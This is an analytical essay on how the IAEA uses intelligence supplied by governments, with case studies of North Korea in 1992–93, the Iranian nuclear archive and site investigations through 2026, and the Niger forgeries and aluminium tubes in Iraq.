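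The Director General, Hans Blix, wanted to use outside information elsewhere too. In December 1991 he told the Board that the IAEA should examine whatever information it could get, including reports from intelligence services. He accepted that governments might have ulterior motives for supplying such reports, but thought ignoring the reports would be a bigger mistake. He proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, to assess the material and recommend whether to use it. The fullest account of the debate that followed is in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020) by Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna whose government has long wanted tighter rules on this subject.

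Western governments supported Blix. Members of the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, worried that the IAEA would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. They also argued that Iraq's cheating was no reason to doubt other states, and that the countries that had sold Iraq the equipment shared the blame.

The Board reached a compromise in February 1992. It reaffirmed the IAEA's right to obtain additional information and visit additional locations under its existing agreements. It also confirmed that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. If a state declares ten kilograms of plutonium, inspectors check correctness by measuring those ten kilograms and completeness by looking for signs that the state has more. Checking completeness requires much more outside information, because a state that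 hides material will not lead inspectors to it.

The Board did not take up Blix's call for all members to report what they knew about violations. The 2010 NPT review conference called on states concerned about a violation to share information, but this was a political appeal, and governments still decide for themselves what to hand over.

### How the IAEA handles a tip

Suppose a government learns from an agent that a workshop in another country is making rotors for gas centrifuges. It can tell the IAEA, tell only its allies, or tell nobody. It might tell nobody if, for instance, only the agent and two other people know about the workshop, because sharing the tip could expose the agent. This is the first point at which a tip can be lost without the IAEA ever knowing about it.

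When the government shares intelligence with the IAEA, very few people there hear about it at first. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, quotes an assessment of the usual routes by two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley. The government gives documents or electronic files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, or it invites officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. Jenkins shares Rauf and Kelley's concern that no established procedure requires the Secretariat to show the material to the accused state or the Board.

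The officials then try to judge whether the material is genuine. They can compare names, dates and technical details with what they already know, and ask the supplier for more. Public information is fairly easy to check because they can contact whoever runs the database. Classified material is harder, partly because governments degrade photographs before sharing them, as Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside*. In the workshop case, the government would probably not let anyone question its agent. Officials who remain unconvinced can decline to use the tip, without telling the Board or the accused state that it existed.

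If the tip seems plausible, analysts compare it with the state's declarations, earlier inspection results, trade records and commercial satellite images. This comparison depends heavily on whether the state has an Additional Protocol in force, which requires wider declarations. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official American commentary, describes these declarations as a critical reference base for comparison with information from elsewhere, including other states. A state with the Protocol in force must declare the manufacture of centrifuge rotors, so the tip is probably harmless if the state has declared this workshop, and there is an inconsistency to investigate if it has not. A state without the Protocol normally does not have to report a rotor workshop, because no nuclear material is involved, so the tip may not contradict anything in its declarations.

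This comparison can produce some evidence of the IAEA's own, such as commercial satellite pictures that show when the workshop went up.

The Secretariat can next ask the state to explain. The written reply becomes part of the IAEA's own record, and inspectors can later test it against what they find. But a question about rotors at a particular address might expose the agent, and a general question about centrifuge research lets the state reply with a general denial. The state may also refuse to discuss papers it has not seen, as Iran has done several times.

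A satisfactory explanation may end the matter. Otherwise, the IAEA can request access, which the state may refuse or delay. A delay of months gives the state time to remove machines, renovate rooms and even take away soil. When inspectors arrive, they may not be able to tell whether the tip was wrong or they came too late.

Once inside, inspectors can take samples, for example by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Laboratories examine individual particles in the dust to find out whether uranium or plutonium has been present and how it was processed. The IAEA first used this technique in Iraq. Until then, only national intelligence services had used it. The results are the strongest evidence the IAEA can produce about undeclared material, because its own staff collected the samples at a known place and time. The IAEA can present the results to the Board without revealing who first suggested the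 visit.

A rotor workshop, however, might contain no uranium. Inspectors would have to rely on the machines they saw, interviews with staff and records of purchases. That would still be the IAEA's own evidence, but the state could more easily argue that the machines had an innocent use.

If the inspectors find a violation, the Statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Each Board member has one vote, and the Board can find non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. It must then call on the state to correct the violation and inform the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. Politics can still keep the Board from acting on a well-supported case. Members may prefer to allow more time for negotiation, or they may doubt the evidence because they dislike the government that supplied the tip.

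### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and inspectors arrived mid-year to check the country's first declaration. The main site was Yongbyon, which had a small reactor and a large plant for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The government called the plant a "radiochemical laboratory".

North Korean officials said they had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single campaign, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of residue from the glove boxes where workers had handled it. Such samples can show when the separation took place, because reprocessing removes americium from plutonium, and more americium then builds up as part of the plutonium decays. The more americium a sample contains relative to its plutonium, the longer ago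 the separation took place. The results from Yongbyon pointed to several campaigns rather than one.

The IAEA now had its own evidence that the declaration was wrong, but it did not know how much plutonium was missing. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed a large quantity of fuel, perhaps the whole core, from the reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant, which looked like radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. Waste from reprocessing retains traces of the fuel it came from, so samples from the stores could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had produced.

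The IAEA asked to visit both places, but North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to the plant. Blix then formally requested a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77 of the safeguards agreement. When North Korea refused again, he took the matter to the Board, and the Secretariat showed its members the American spy satellite images. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the members as "stunned to silence". Until then, the IAEA had been reluctant even to accept outside information.

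The Board accepted the use of the images and demanded the inspection without delay, the first time it had used its power to do so. North Korea rejected the demand and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which also failed to secure access. Direct negotiations between the United States and North Korea eventually led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, which froze the facilities at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision.

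It helped the IAEA that its own samples had already contradicted North Korea's account by the time the Board saw the images, so members did not have to rely on the American government's word alone. If the images had come first, North Korea could have dismissed them as American propaganda about two military buildings. It also helped, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, that the suspected activity was at or next to declared facilities, where inspectors were already working. A plant far from Yongbyon would have left no traces in the glove boxes there.

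The images, however, never led to any evidence of the IAEA's own. They looked convincing and the Board was willing to act on them, but the request for access failed, so nobody took samples at the two structures. Inspectors could show that North Korea's declaration was false, but without those samples they could not establish how much plutonium the country had.

This history also counts against a claim by Maslov and Ustinov that information from third parties was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. They list six cases up to 2011: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In North Korea, the IAEA used outside information to decide where to look next, but it had already detected the false declaration from its own samples. In Romania, a new government asked for a special inspection to clarify what its predecessor had done. The claim is more persuasive for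 Syria, where the IAEA had much less evidence of its own.

### The dispute over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

For most of the next two decades, the IAEA used outside information with less public argument. Public argument resumed in 2012 over a change in how the Secretariat planned ordinary inspections. Traditionally, the number of inspections had depended largely on the type of facility and the amount of nuclear material there. Under the State-Level Concept, the Secretariat would consider everything it knew about a country and design checks for that country as a whole. Two states with similar reactors might then receive quite different inspections.

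The change was meant to let inspectors spend less time on facilities that caused no concern and more on looking for hidden ones, because nuclear activity was growing faster than the inspection budget. But it also meant that a foreign intelligence report might affect how closely the IAEA inspected a state that nobody had openly accused of anything. Hibbs thinks the Secretariat had explained itself badly, introducing one new label after another while many governments lost track of what was changing. In September 2012, member states asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept to the Board.

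Russia was the most powerful critic. Its diplomats changed the Secretariat's term for safeguards, "information-driven", to "intelligence-driven". Hibbs explains that Moscow feared bad information might give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries friendly to Russia. Moscow had also disliked the IAEA's handling of information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. Russia wanted member states to formally approve the new approach before it went further.

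Iran claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries. Its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that Western governments wanted to use the new approach to pry into the national security affairs of mainly developing countries. Iran was under investigation at the time and had an interest in discrediting the evidence against it. But developing states had raised similar objections in 1991, before the Iranian case began, and most of them had no intelligence services that could check an accusation or bring a comparable one against a stronger state.

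The Secretariat consulted member states in 2013 and 2014 and then issued a long explanatory document, GOV/2014/41. According to Maslov and Ustinov, this was the first time the IAEA had described its procedures for handling information from third parties. In the document, the Secretariat describes such information as a small but sometimes important part of the information the IAEA has, and says that it reviews third-party information critically and checks it against other safeguards information. Maslov and Ustinov think the document sets no clear limits on what the Secretariat may use.

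At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Russia's representative, Grigory Berdennikov, accepted that the Secretariat had the right to use all relevant information but objected that governments had to take its choices on trust. He argued that if the Secretariat used information that its own inspections had not produced, it should disclose where the information came from and be ready to defend it in an open discussion at the Board.

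Disclosure would give an accused state a fairer chance to answer and make it harder for a hostile government to plant a false report, but its effects would depend heavily on the type of source. The United States could have met Berdennikov's condition in the North Korean case, since the Board saw the satellite images and knew who had supplied them. A government with an agent in a rotor workshop could not meet the condition without endangering the agent, and would probably keep the tip to itself.

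The case for disclosure also depends on how the Secretariat uses the information. The case is good when the Secretariat relies on a foreign report to conclude that a state has cheated, but weaker when the report only helps inspectors choose a building to visit, because they will then have their own observations to show. Maslov and Ustinov describe the Russian position as covering both inspection planning and final conclusions, which would rule out many tips before anyone could check them.

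Rauf and Kelley suggest borrowing a procedure from the bodies that oversee the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing. There, the accusing state has to present its case and supporting information to an executive council, and the accused state can reply before the council decides what to do about an inspection. The government that collected the intelligence, rather than the Secretariat, would then have to defend it. The procedure would also warn the accused state before inspectors arrived, and some governments would not make an accusation if they had to do so openly.

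The IAEA adopted neither proposal. Western governments rejected the Russian one as micromanagement of the Secretariat, and Maslov and Ustinov were still complaining about the rejection in 2020. They acknowledge that nobody now directly disputes the Secretariat's right to analyse information from third parties. Acton observed in 2014 that intelligence sharing seemed to have become more common, especially in the investigation of Iran. Governments had broadly accepted that the IAEA may use their intelligence, provided it looks for corroboration, but had not agreed on who else should be able to examine it. The Secretariat still decides how much to reveal about its sources, within any limits the supplying government sets.

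## What did the IAEA do with the Iranian nuclear archive?

In January 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel later gave the files to the IAEA. Over the next seven years the IAEA investigated four places that Iran had never declared. It took samples at three and found uranium at each. In June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. By November 2026, after two rounds of Israeli and American attacks, inspectors could no longer check most of the nuclear material that Iran had declared.

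### The "alleged studies"

The IAEA had received foreign intelligence about Iranian weapons work before the archive. From 2005 the United States, and later other governments, gave it documents that became known as the "alleged studies". They described work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile to carry a new payload. Iran called them forgeries. Some of these governments did not let the IAEA give Iran copies, which made it harder for Iran to reply in detail.

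The IAEA set out its evidence in November 2011. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* lists the twelve areas the evidence covered, from procurement and detonators to fitting a warhead on a missile. The evidence pointed to an organised programme, the Amad Plan, which senior officials halted in late 2003, though some of the work may have resumed afterwards.

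The IAEA's attempts to confirm these documents had mixed results. It established that two workshops named in the missile papers existed and could have done the work described. Its evidence about a neutron source, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction, turned out weaker than it had thought. Inspectors had visited Parchin, a military site, in 2005 and sampled some of its buildings. In 2012 the IAEA asked for access to another building there, where it suspected Iran had carried out explosive tests in a chamber. It obtained samples from that building only in September 2015, after Iran had done extensive construction work. The samples contained man-made uranium particles and did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals in the building, but the IAEA reached no definite view of what had happened there.

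In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003, and that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. It found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. The Board voted unanimously to close the inquiry, a step required before the 2015 nuclear deal could take effect.

### The raid and the files

Of the sources used here, *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) gives the fullest account of the theft. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute critical of the nuclear deal. After the deal, Iran collected its nuclear files from around the country and put them in an ordinary warehouse in the Shorabad district of Tehran, without round-the-clock guards. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began watching the transfer in early 2016. On the night of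 31 January 2018, its agents broke in and spent six and a half hours cutting open safes. They left with about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, which held another 55,000 files. Israeli officials estimate that this was 20 to 50 per cent of the archive.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive to the press on 30 April 2018, a few days before the United States left the nuclear deal. He had opposed the deal for years, so the timing gave sceptics a reason to suspect the evidence.

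According to FDD, the files show that by 2003 Iran had designed a nuclear weapon and planned to build five warheads. They also describe a planned underground test site and a tunnel complex at Parchin, probably for making weapon components from uranium. "Deception folders" recorded what Iranian officials had told inspectors, so that later answers would match. In a 2003 memo, an official explained that the programme would split into an open part, at universities and institutes, and a secret part, without losing any staff.

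FDD argues that the files contradict the 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The IAEA had already reported that some work continued after 2003, so the files contradict its earlier findings less on this point. The larger correction was to its account of how far Iran had got before the halt. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center, whom FDD quotes, concluded in 2019 that the IAEA's 2015 assessment "was not correct" and that Iran had made considerable progress on nearly every part of a weapon.

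Israel chose who could examine the documents and showed selections to American journalists and the Harvard group, among others. FDD reports that American and British intelligence officials judged the files genuine. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) states that the IAEA has the whole collection. Albright runs a Washington institute that has studied the archive closely, and Stricker works at FDD. The IAEA has not discussed the archive publicly. Its reports refer only to "safeguards-relevant information", so an outside reader usually cannot tell which of its questions to Iran came from an Israeli document.

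### Turquzabad

A separate Israeli tip led inspectors to the first site they visited. Netanyahu told the United Nations on 27 September 2018 that Iran had a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, about five kilometres from the first. He claimed that it held equipment and material from the weapons programme, and that Iran had begun emptying it after losing the archive. He also complained that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question about the files. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied that the IAEA took no information at face value and sent inspectors only where it needed to, as Maslov and Ustinov recount.

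According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a report to the Board, commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at the warehouse from early November 2018. In January 2019 the IAEA asked whether Iran had kept nuclear material there, and Iran said it had not. In February the IAEA asked about containers that had moved in and out since 2010, and later that month inspectors took samples.

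The samples contained natural uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people had processed the uranium. The particles' composition suggested that they came from conversion, the chemical stage between ore and enrichment. Further analysis found a few other kinds of particle, including low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. These resembled particles that the IAEA had found in Iran years earlier on imported centrifuge parts.

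Iranian officials suggested that a private company had used the warehouse for equipment from a uranium mine, and that the equipment had contaminated it. Such equipment would not by itself explain enriched uranium. Iran later raised the possibility of sabotage by a third party but offered no evidence. In August 2023 it told the IAEA that workers had dismantled all the containers on site, but the IAEA believed that some had left intact. The IAEA still does not know where the contents are.

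### The three older sites

In July and August 2019 the IAEA sent Iran questions about activities elsewhere, along with supporting documents and photographs. The Arms Control Association says this wider investigation began when Israel shared the archive. The archive was therefore probably the source of the leads, although the IAEA has never confirmed this.

Varamin, near Tehran, appeared to have been a small uranium plant that Iran demolished in 2004. Marivan, near Abadeh in central Iran, had bunkers where Iran had tested explosives, with a group of support buildings nearby. The IAEA had information that Iran had planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. Iran did not answer the IAEA's questions about either site, and in January 2020 it refused inspectors access to them. It allowed access after an agreement on 26 August 2020, and the samples inspectors took at both sites contained processed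 uranium.

Iran said the Varamin plant had made sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical. Neither the satellite images from 1999 to 2004 nor the samples supported this. The IAEA concluded that Iran had used the site from 1999 to 2003 to process uranium ore into uranium oxide. Iran may also have made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA also had indications, supported by its samples, that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad.

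Iran gave a more plausible explanation for the uranium particles at Marivan, attributing them to a mine and laboratory that an organisation from another country had run there until 1994. In 2021 that country told the IAEA that Iran's information showed no link between the organisation's work and the particles. After Iran supplied more details about the laboratory, the IAEA accepted the explanation as "possible" and in May 2023 said it had no further questions. It did not withdraw its view that Iran had carried out explosive experiments at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors.

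The fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, was already well known. An Iranian opposition group had named it in 2003, and Iran had levelled it by the time inspectors came in June 2004. According to an Iranian note that the IAEA circulated in 2022, the inspectors took soil and plant samples and found no contamination. Albright and colleagues maintain that Iran cleared the site too thoroughly for sampling to be possible. Even if it was possible, a clean sample from a levelled site would prove little.

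In 2019 the IAEA had new information about a disc of natural uranium metal that someone in Iran had drilled and processed in 2003, but it did not know where this work had taken place. Further analysis pointed to Lavisan-Shian, but the IAEA decided that returning there would be of no value. Its inspectors instead looked for the disc at a declared laboratory in Tehran that had once made ten similar discs weighing about 10 kilograms in total. They could not identify it, and Iran might have melted it down and recast it with declared material. The IAEA nevertheless concluded that Iran had drilled at least one disc at Lavisan-Shian and chemically treated the flakes at least twice. In 2022 it told Iran that it had no more questions.

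| Site | Origin of the lead | Access | Samples | Iran's explanation | IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Israel's public statement, September 2018 | February 2019 | Processed natural uranium, with some low-enriched and depleted particles | Contaminated mining equipment; later, possible sabotage | Store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009–2018; contents missing |
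| Varamin | Undisclosed; probably the archive | 2020, after a refusal in January | Processed uranium | Sodium sulphate plant; possible sabotage | Undeclared pilot plant for uranium, 1999–2003; particles unexplained |
| Marivan | Undisclosed; probably the archive | 2020, after a refusal in January | Processed uranium | Foreign-run mine and laboratory; possible sabotage | Explosive experiments in 2003; mine a "possible" source of the uranium; no further questions since 2023 |
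| Lavisan-Shian | Site publicly known since 2003; source on the disc undisclosed, probably the archive | June 2004 only | No contamination in 2004, according to Iran | No nuclear material there | Undeclared work on uranium metal in 2003; no further questions since 2022 |

The evidence is therefore stronger at some sites than at others. For Turquzabad and Varamin, the IAEA has its own samples and its own analysis of satellite images, and Iran's explanations are inconsistent with both. At Marivan, the IAEA's samples show that uranium was present, but the account of explosive tests comes largely from documents and photographs. At Lavisan-Shian, no sample supports the conclusion about the disc. That conclusion may be right, but it would be the most open to doubt if the Israeli files were forged.

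### From questions to a finding of non-compliance

The Board first took up the new evidence in June 2020, when it called on Iran to admit inspectors to Varamin and Marivan. Russia and China voted against. According to Maslov and Ustinov, this was the first time in almost ten years that the Board had needed a vote to adopt a resolution on safeguards. In further resolutions in June and November 2022, it demanded that Iran credibly explain the uranium and say where the missing material was. The Director General, by then Rafael Grossi, had reported that without this information the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's declarations were correct and complete.

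In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Most of its information about individual sites was already known, but it connected the sites for the first time. Albright and colleagues summarise the connections. Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to one undeclared, structured nuclear programme in the early 2000s. When Iran closed Varamin, it sorted the equipment by contamination and by whether it was essential, and filled thirteen shipping containers. Iran later kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad.

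The 2025 report also assessed that Iran had made neutron sources from the drilled uranium and tested them in scaled-down implosion devices, and that four explosive tests at Marivan had used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. These details fit a bomb programme, but outsiders cannot check them, and finding uranium particles could not confirm them. The IAEA stressed that calling the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan "no longer outstanding" did not mean that Iran had resolved them.

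On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that the resolution relied on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The IAEA could not tell whether the old uranium had been used up, was mixed with declared material or remained outside safeguards. Iran called the resolution political and announced that it would equip a third enrichment plant.

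### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The timing alone does not show that the Board's finding caused the attack, since an operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. Its main nuclear targets were also enrichment plants that Iran had declared, rather than the four old sites. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend diplomatically, but whether Israel would have waited without it is unclear.

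The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started and withdrew its staff at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. On 9 September in Cairo, he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. The United Nations sanctions that the nuclear deal had suspended also came back into force in 2025.

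Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian text of a later IAEA report, gives the chronology for 2026. In February the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Iran refused the agency's request for access. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, including further nuclear sites. Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June that provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but three weeks later Trump declared it over.

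In June 2026 the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance and added to it Iran's refusal to account for its declared material. On 9 September it referred the case to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions. This was the first such referral of Iran in twenty years, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Council was unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any measure, and they had joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis.

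Iran argued that it now had a different reason for refusing. Its ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. In October Iran sent the IAEA a note disputing the resolution. Grossi answered that the votes of 2025 and 2026 had not reopened the questions the Board closed in 2015. Those votes concerned undeclared nuclear material that the IAEA had identified since 2020 and Iran had still not explained.

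Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked Iran for access at a Security Council meeting on 27 October. According to his next report to the Board, on 13 November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September and October but still had not been to any of the bombed facilities. Iran maintained that inspections there could not resume while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 17 November, the day before Grossi addressed the Board, American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island.

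At the IAEA Board meeting, Grossi proposed gradual, technical steps towards the inspectors' return. The United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that no technical reason prevented access, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

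Much more nuclear material is now unaccounted for than when the IAEA opened the archive investigation. The disputed discs from 2003 amounted to about 10 kilograms of natural uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb core without enrichment. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this. In September Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" over the stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. The term refers to the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and measurements that had let inspectors track the uranium. The IAEA can no longer give other states any assurance that Iran has not diverted the material, though its inability to verify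 is not evidence of diversion.

### Did the IAEA move too slowly?

FDD argued in August 2019 that the IAEA had a legal duty to inspect every site, item and activity in the archive promptly. Under the model agreement, the purpose of safeguards is the "timely detection" of diverted material. FDD thought the IAEA's leaders were holding back to protect the nuclear deal. It also complained that the IAEA had become much less open about its work in Iran since the deal.

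After Netanyahu's presentation in April 2018, the IAEA took almost fifteen months to ask its first questions about the uranium disc. It took about five months to collect its first samples at Turquzabad after the site was publicly named.

The amount of evidence lost to these delays depends on the site. Iran had levelled Lavisan-Shian and cleared Varamin by 2004, so another year made little difference there. At Turquzabad, satellite images show items leaving between mid-July and mid-August 2018, before Netanyahu named the place. Only an earlier private warning from Israel could have brought inspectors there in time to see them. Inspectors who went the day after his speech would have missed those items but arrived before the scraping that began in November, and might have found more.

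Marivan is the site that best supports FDD's argument. Iran began demolishing the support buildings there in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it about the uranium at Turquzabad and a month before the IAEA asked about Marivan. An earlier request might have let inspectors see the buildings. But Iran caused the later seven-month delay, from January to August 2020, by refusing access.

FDD suspected that the IAEA was doing nothing partly because the agency kept its work secret. By the time FDD's monograph appeared, inspectors had already found uranium at Turquzabad, and the IAEA had sent its questions about the other places. FDD knew of press reports about the uranium but could not have known about the letters, which were confidential. The evidence suggests that the IAEA's silence made careful checking hard to distinguish from reluctance, but it does not show that the agency suppressed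 the case to save the deal.

Inspecting everything would also go beyond the IAEA's main job in such a case, which is to account for nuclear material. Albright and colleagues count roughly fifteen other major sites in the archive and criticise the 2025 report for leaving most of them out. At some, Iranian engineers may have worked only on designs or missile parts, so there would be no uranium to find. Still, the IAEA has not publicly explained why it chose these four sites.

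### Did the IAEA act on false papers?

In March 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it was not obliged to reply to papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services. Four years later, it still maintained that there had never been any location to declare and that the IAEA's claims lacked authentic evidence, according to the state news agency, IRNA (2024). Maslov and Ustinov thought the archive might be either genuine or an Israeli operation, and argued that the IAEA's secrecy left member states with no way to judge.

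Israel had no right to break into the warehouse, but stolen papers can be accurate, and the safeguards texts do not exclude information from IAEA checks because of how a government obtained it. The claim that the papers were forged is a separate complaint, and it would undermine the investigation if the IAEA had relied on them alone.

The findings at Turquzabad and Varamin did not depend on the archive being authentic. IAEA inspectors collected the samples themselves, and the results contradicted Iran's claim that there was nothing to declare. Even if every page of the archive were forged, Iran would still have to explain the processed uranium at both places. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if forged papers had led inspectors to uranium at sites that Iran had not declared.

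Iran has suggested sabotage, which would explain the uranium without a coincidence, because a service that could empty the warehouse might also have scattered uranium dust. Particle analysis cannot rule this out, since it can identify the uranium but not who left it. But Iran has produced no evidence of sabotage. A saboteur would also have needed to plant material consistent with each site's history, and sabotage would not explain Iran's demolition and earth-moving.

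In 2022 Iran called the photographs of the Marivan bunkers "fabricated". The IAEA replied that they matched its satellite images and what its inspectors had seen when they visited. This is evidence that the photographs show the site, but it does not confirm what the accompanying papers claim about the experiments inside the bunkers.

The samples also cannot authenticate the warhead design, the plan for five weapons or the memo about hiding the programme. They do not show that the uranium at Marivan came from weapons work, since the IAEA accepts that a mine might explain it. On those questions a government has to rely on the documents themselves, on American and British assurances, and on how well the documents match earlier intelligence. That evidence is fairly strong, but it has not persuaded Russia or China. Their diplomats also cannot examine the whole archive unless Israel or the IAEA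 shows it to them.

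## What happens when the intelligence is false, or inspectors are used for spying?

The IAEA's own samples from Turquzabad supported a foreign tip. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, inspectors checked many foreign claims and found little to support them. A few years earlier, the United States had used a United Nations inspectorate in Iraq to collect intelligence for itself.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear work. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, handled the rest.

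### The Niger letters and the aluminium tubes

Several governments gave the IAEA documents about an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both countries denied the agreement when the IAEA asked about it. Iraq added that one of its officials had toured several African countries in February 1999, which might have started the story. These denials proved little, since both governments would probably have denied a real sale too.

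The IAEA then compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of correspondence from various parts of Niger's government. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic", and that outside experts agreed (IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). A month later, the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called them forgeries.

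American intelligence did not defend the papers. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, a memorandum of 11 March 2003, explains that a foreign government had supplied them to the United States. Washington passed them to the IAEA only in February, after the IAEA asked for information, and expressed concern about their veracity. The IAEA therefore needed at most five weeks to show that the American copies were false. But President Bush had already told Congress on 28 January, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

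According to the State Department's International Information Programs, Blix said in 2000 that inspectors should want intelligence from several sources because there was a lot of disinformation. The Niger papers came from several governments, but that would have been reassuring only if the governments had learned of the sale independently, because governments can easily pass one another the same forgery.

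Exposing a forged document does not disprove the claim it was meant to support. The IAEA warned the Council against concluding that Iraq had never sought to import uranium, although it had found no sign of an attempt since 1990. Lord Butler's official British review concluded in 2004 that the British claim was well founded, because it relied on other intelligence about the 1999 visit.

Iraq really had tried to buy aluminium tubes, in breach of United Nations sanctions, but their purpose was disputed. Warrick (2003), in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, recalled that President Bush had said in two major speeches that the tubes were for gas centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets. This explanation drew suspicion partly because Iraq had specified tighter manufacturing tolerances than a simple rocket seemed to need.

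The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts, who studied Iraqi design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed the people involved. They found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies performed badly and the project stalled several times. Each time, a committee reviewed it and changed the specifications. The strange tolerances apparently resulted from this bureaucratic muddle.

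Iraq could have tailored some of these records. The experts also argued on engineering grounds, which depended less on Iraqi honesty, that the tubes would have needed considerable redesign to work in centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed it. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and kept the question under review.

### Visits to suspected sites

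By mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations before it left. Some of these inspections followed tips from governments. *Briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reports that one tip led to a private house containing documents, mostly about using lasers to enrich uranium. The documents were real, but they concerned Iraq's programme before 1991 and did not change the IAEA's conclusions.

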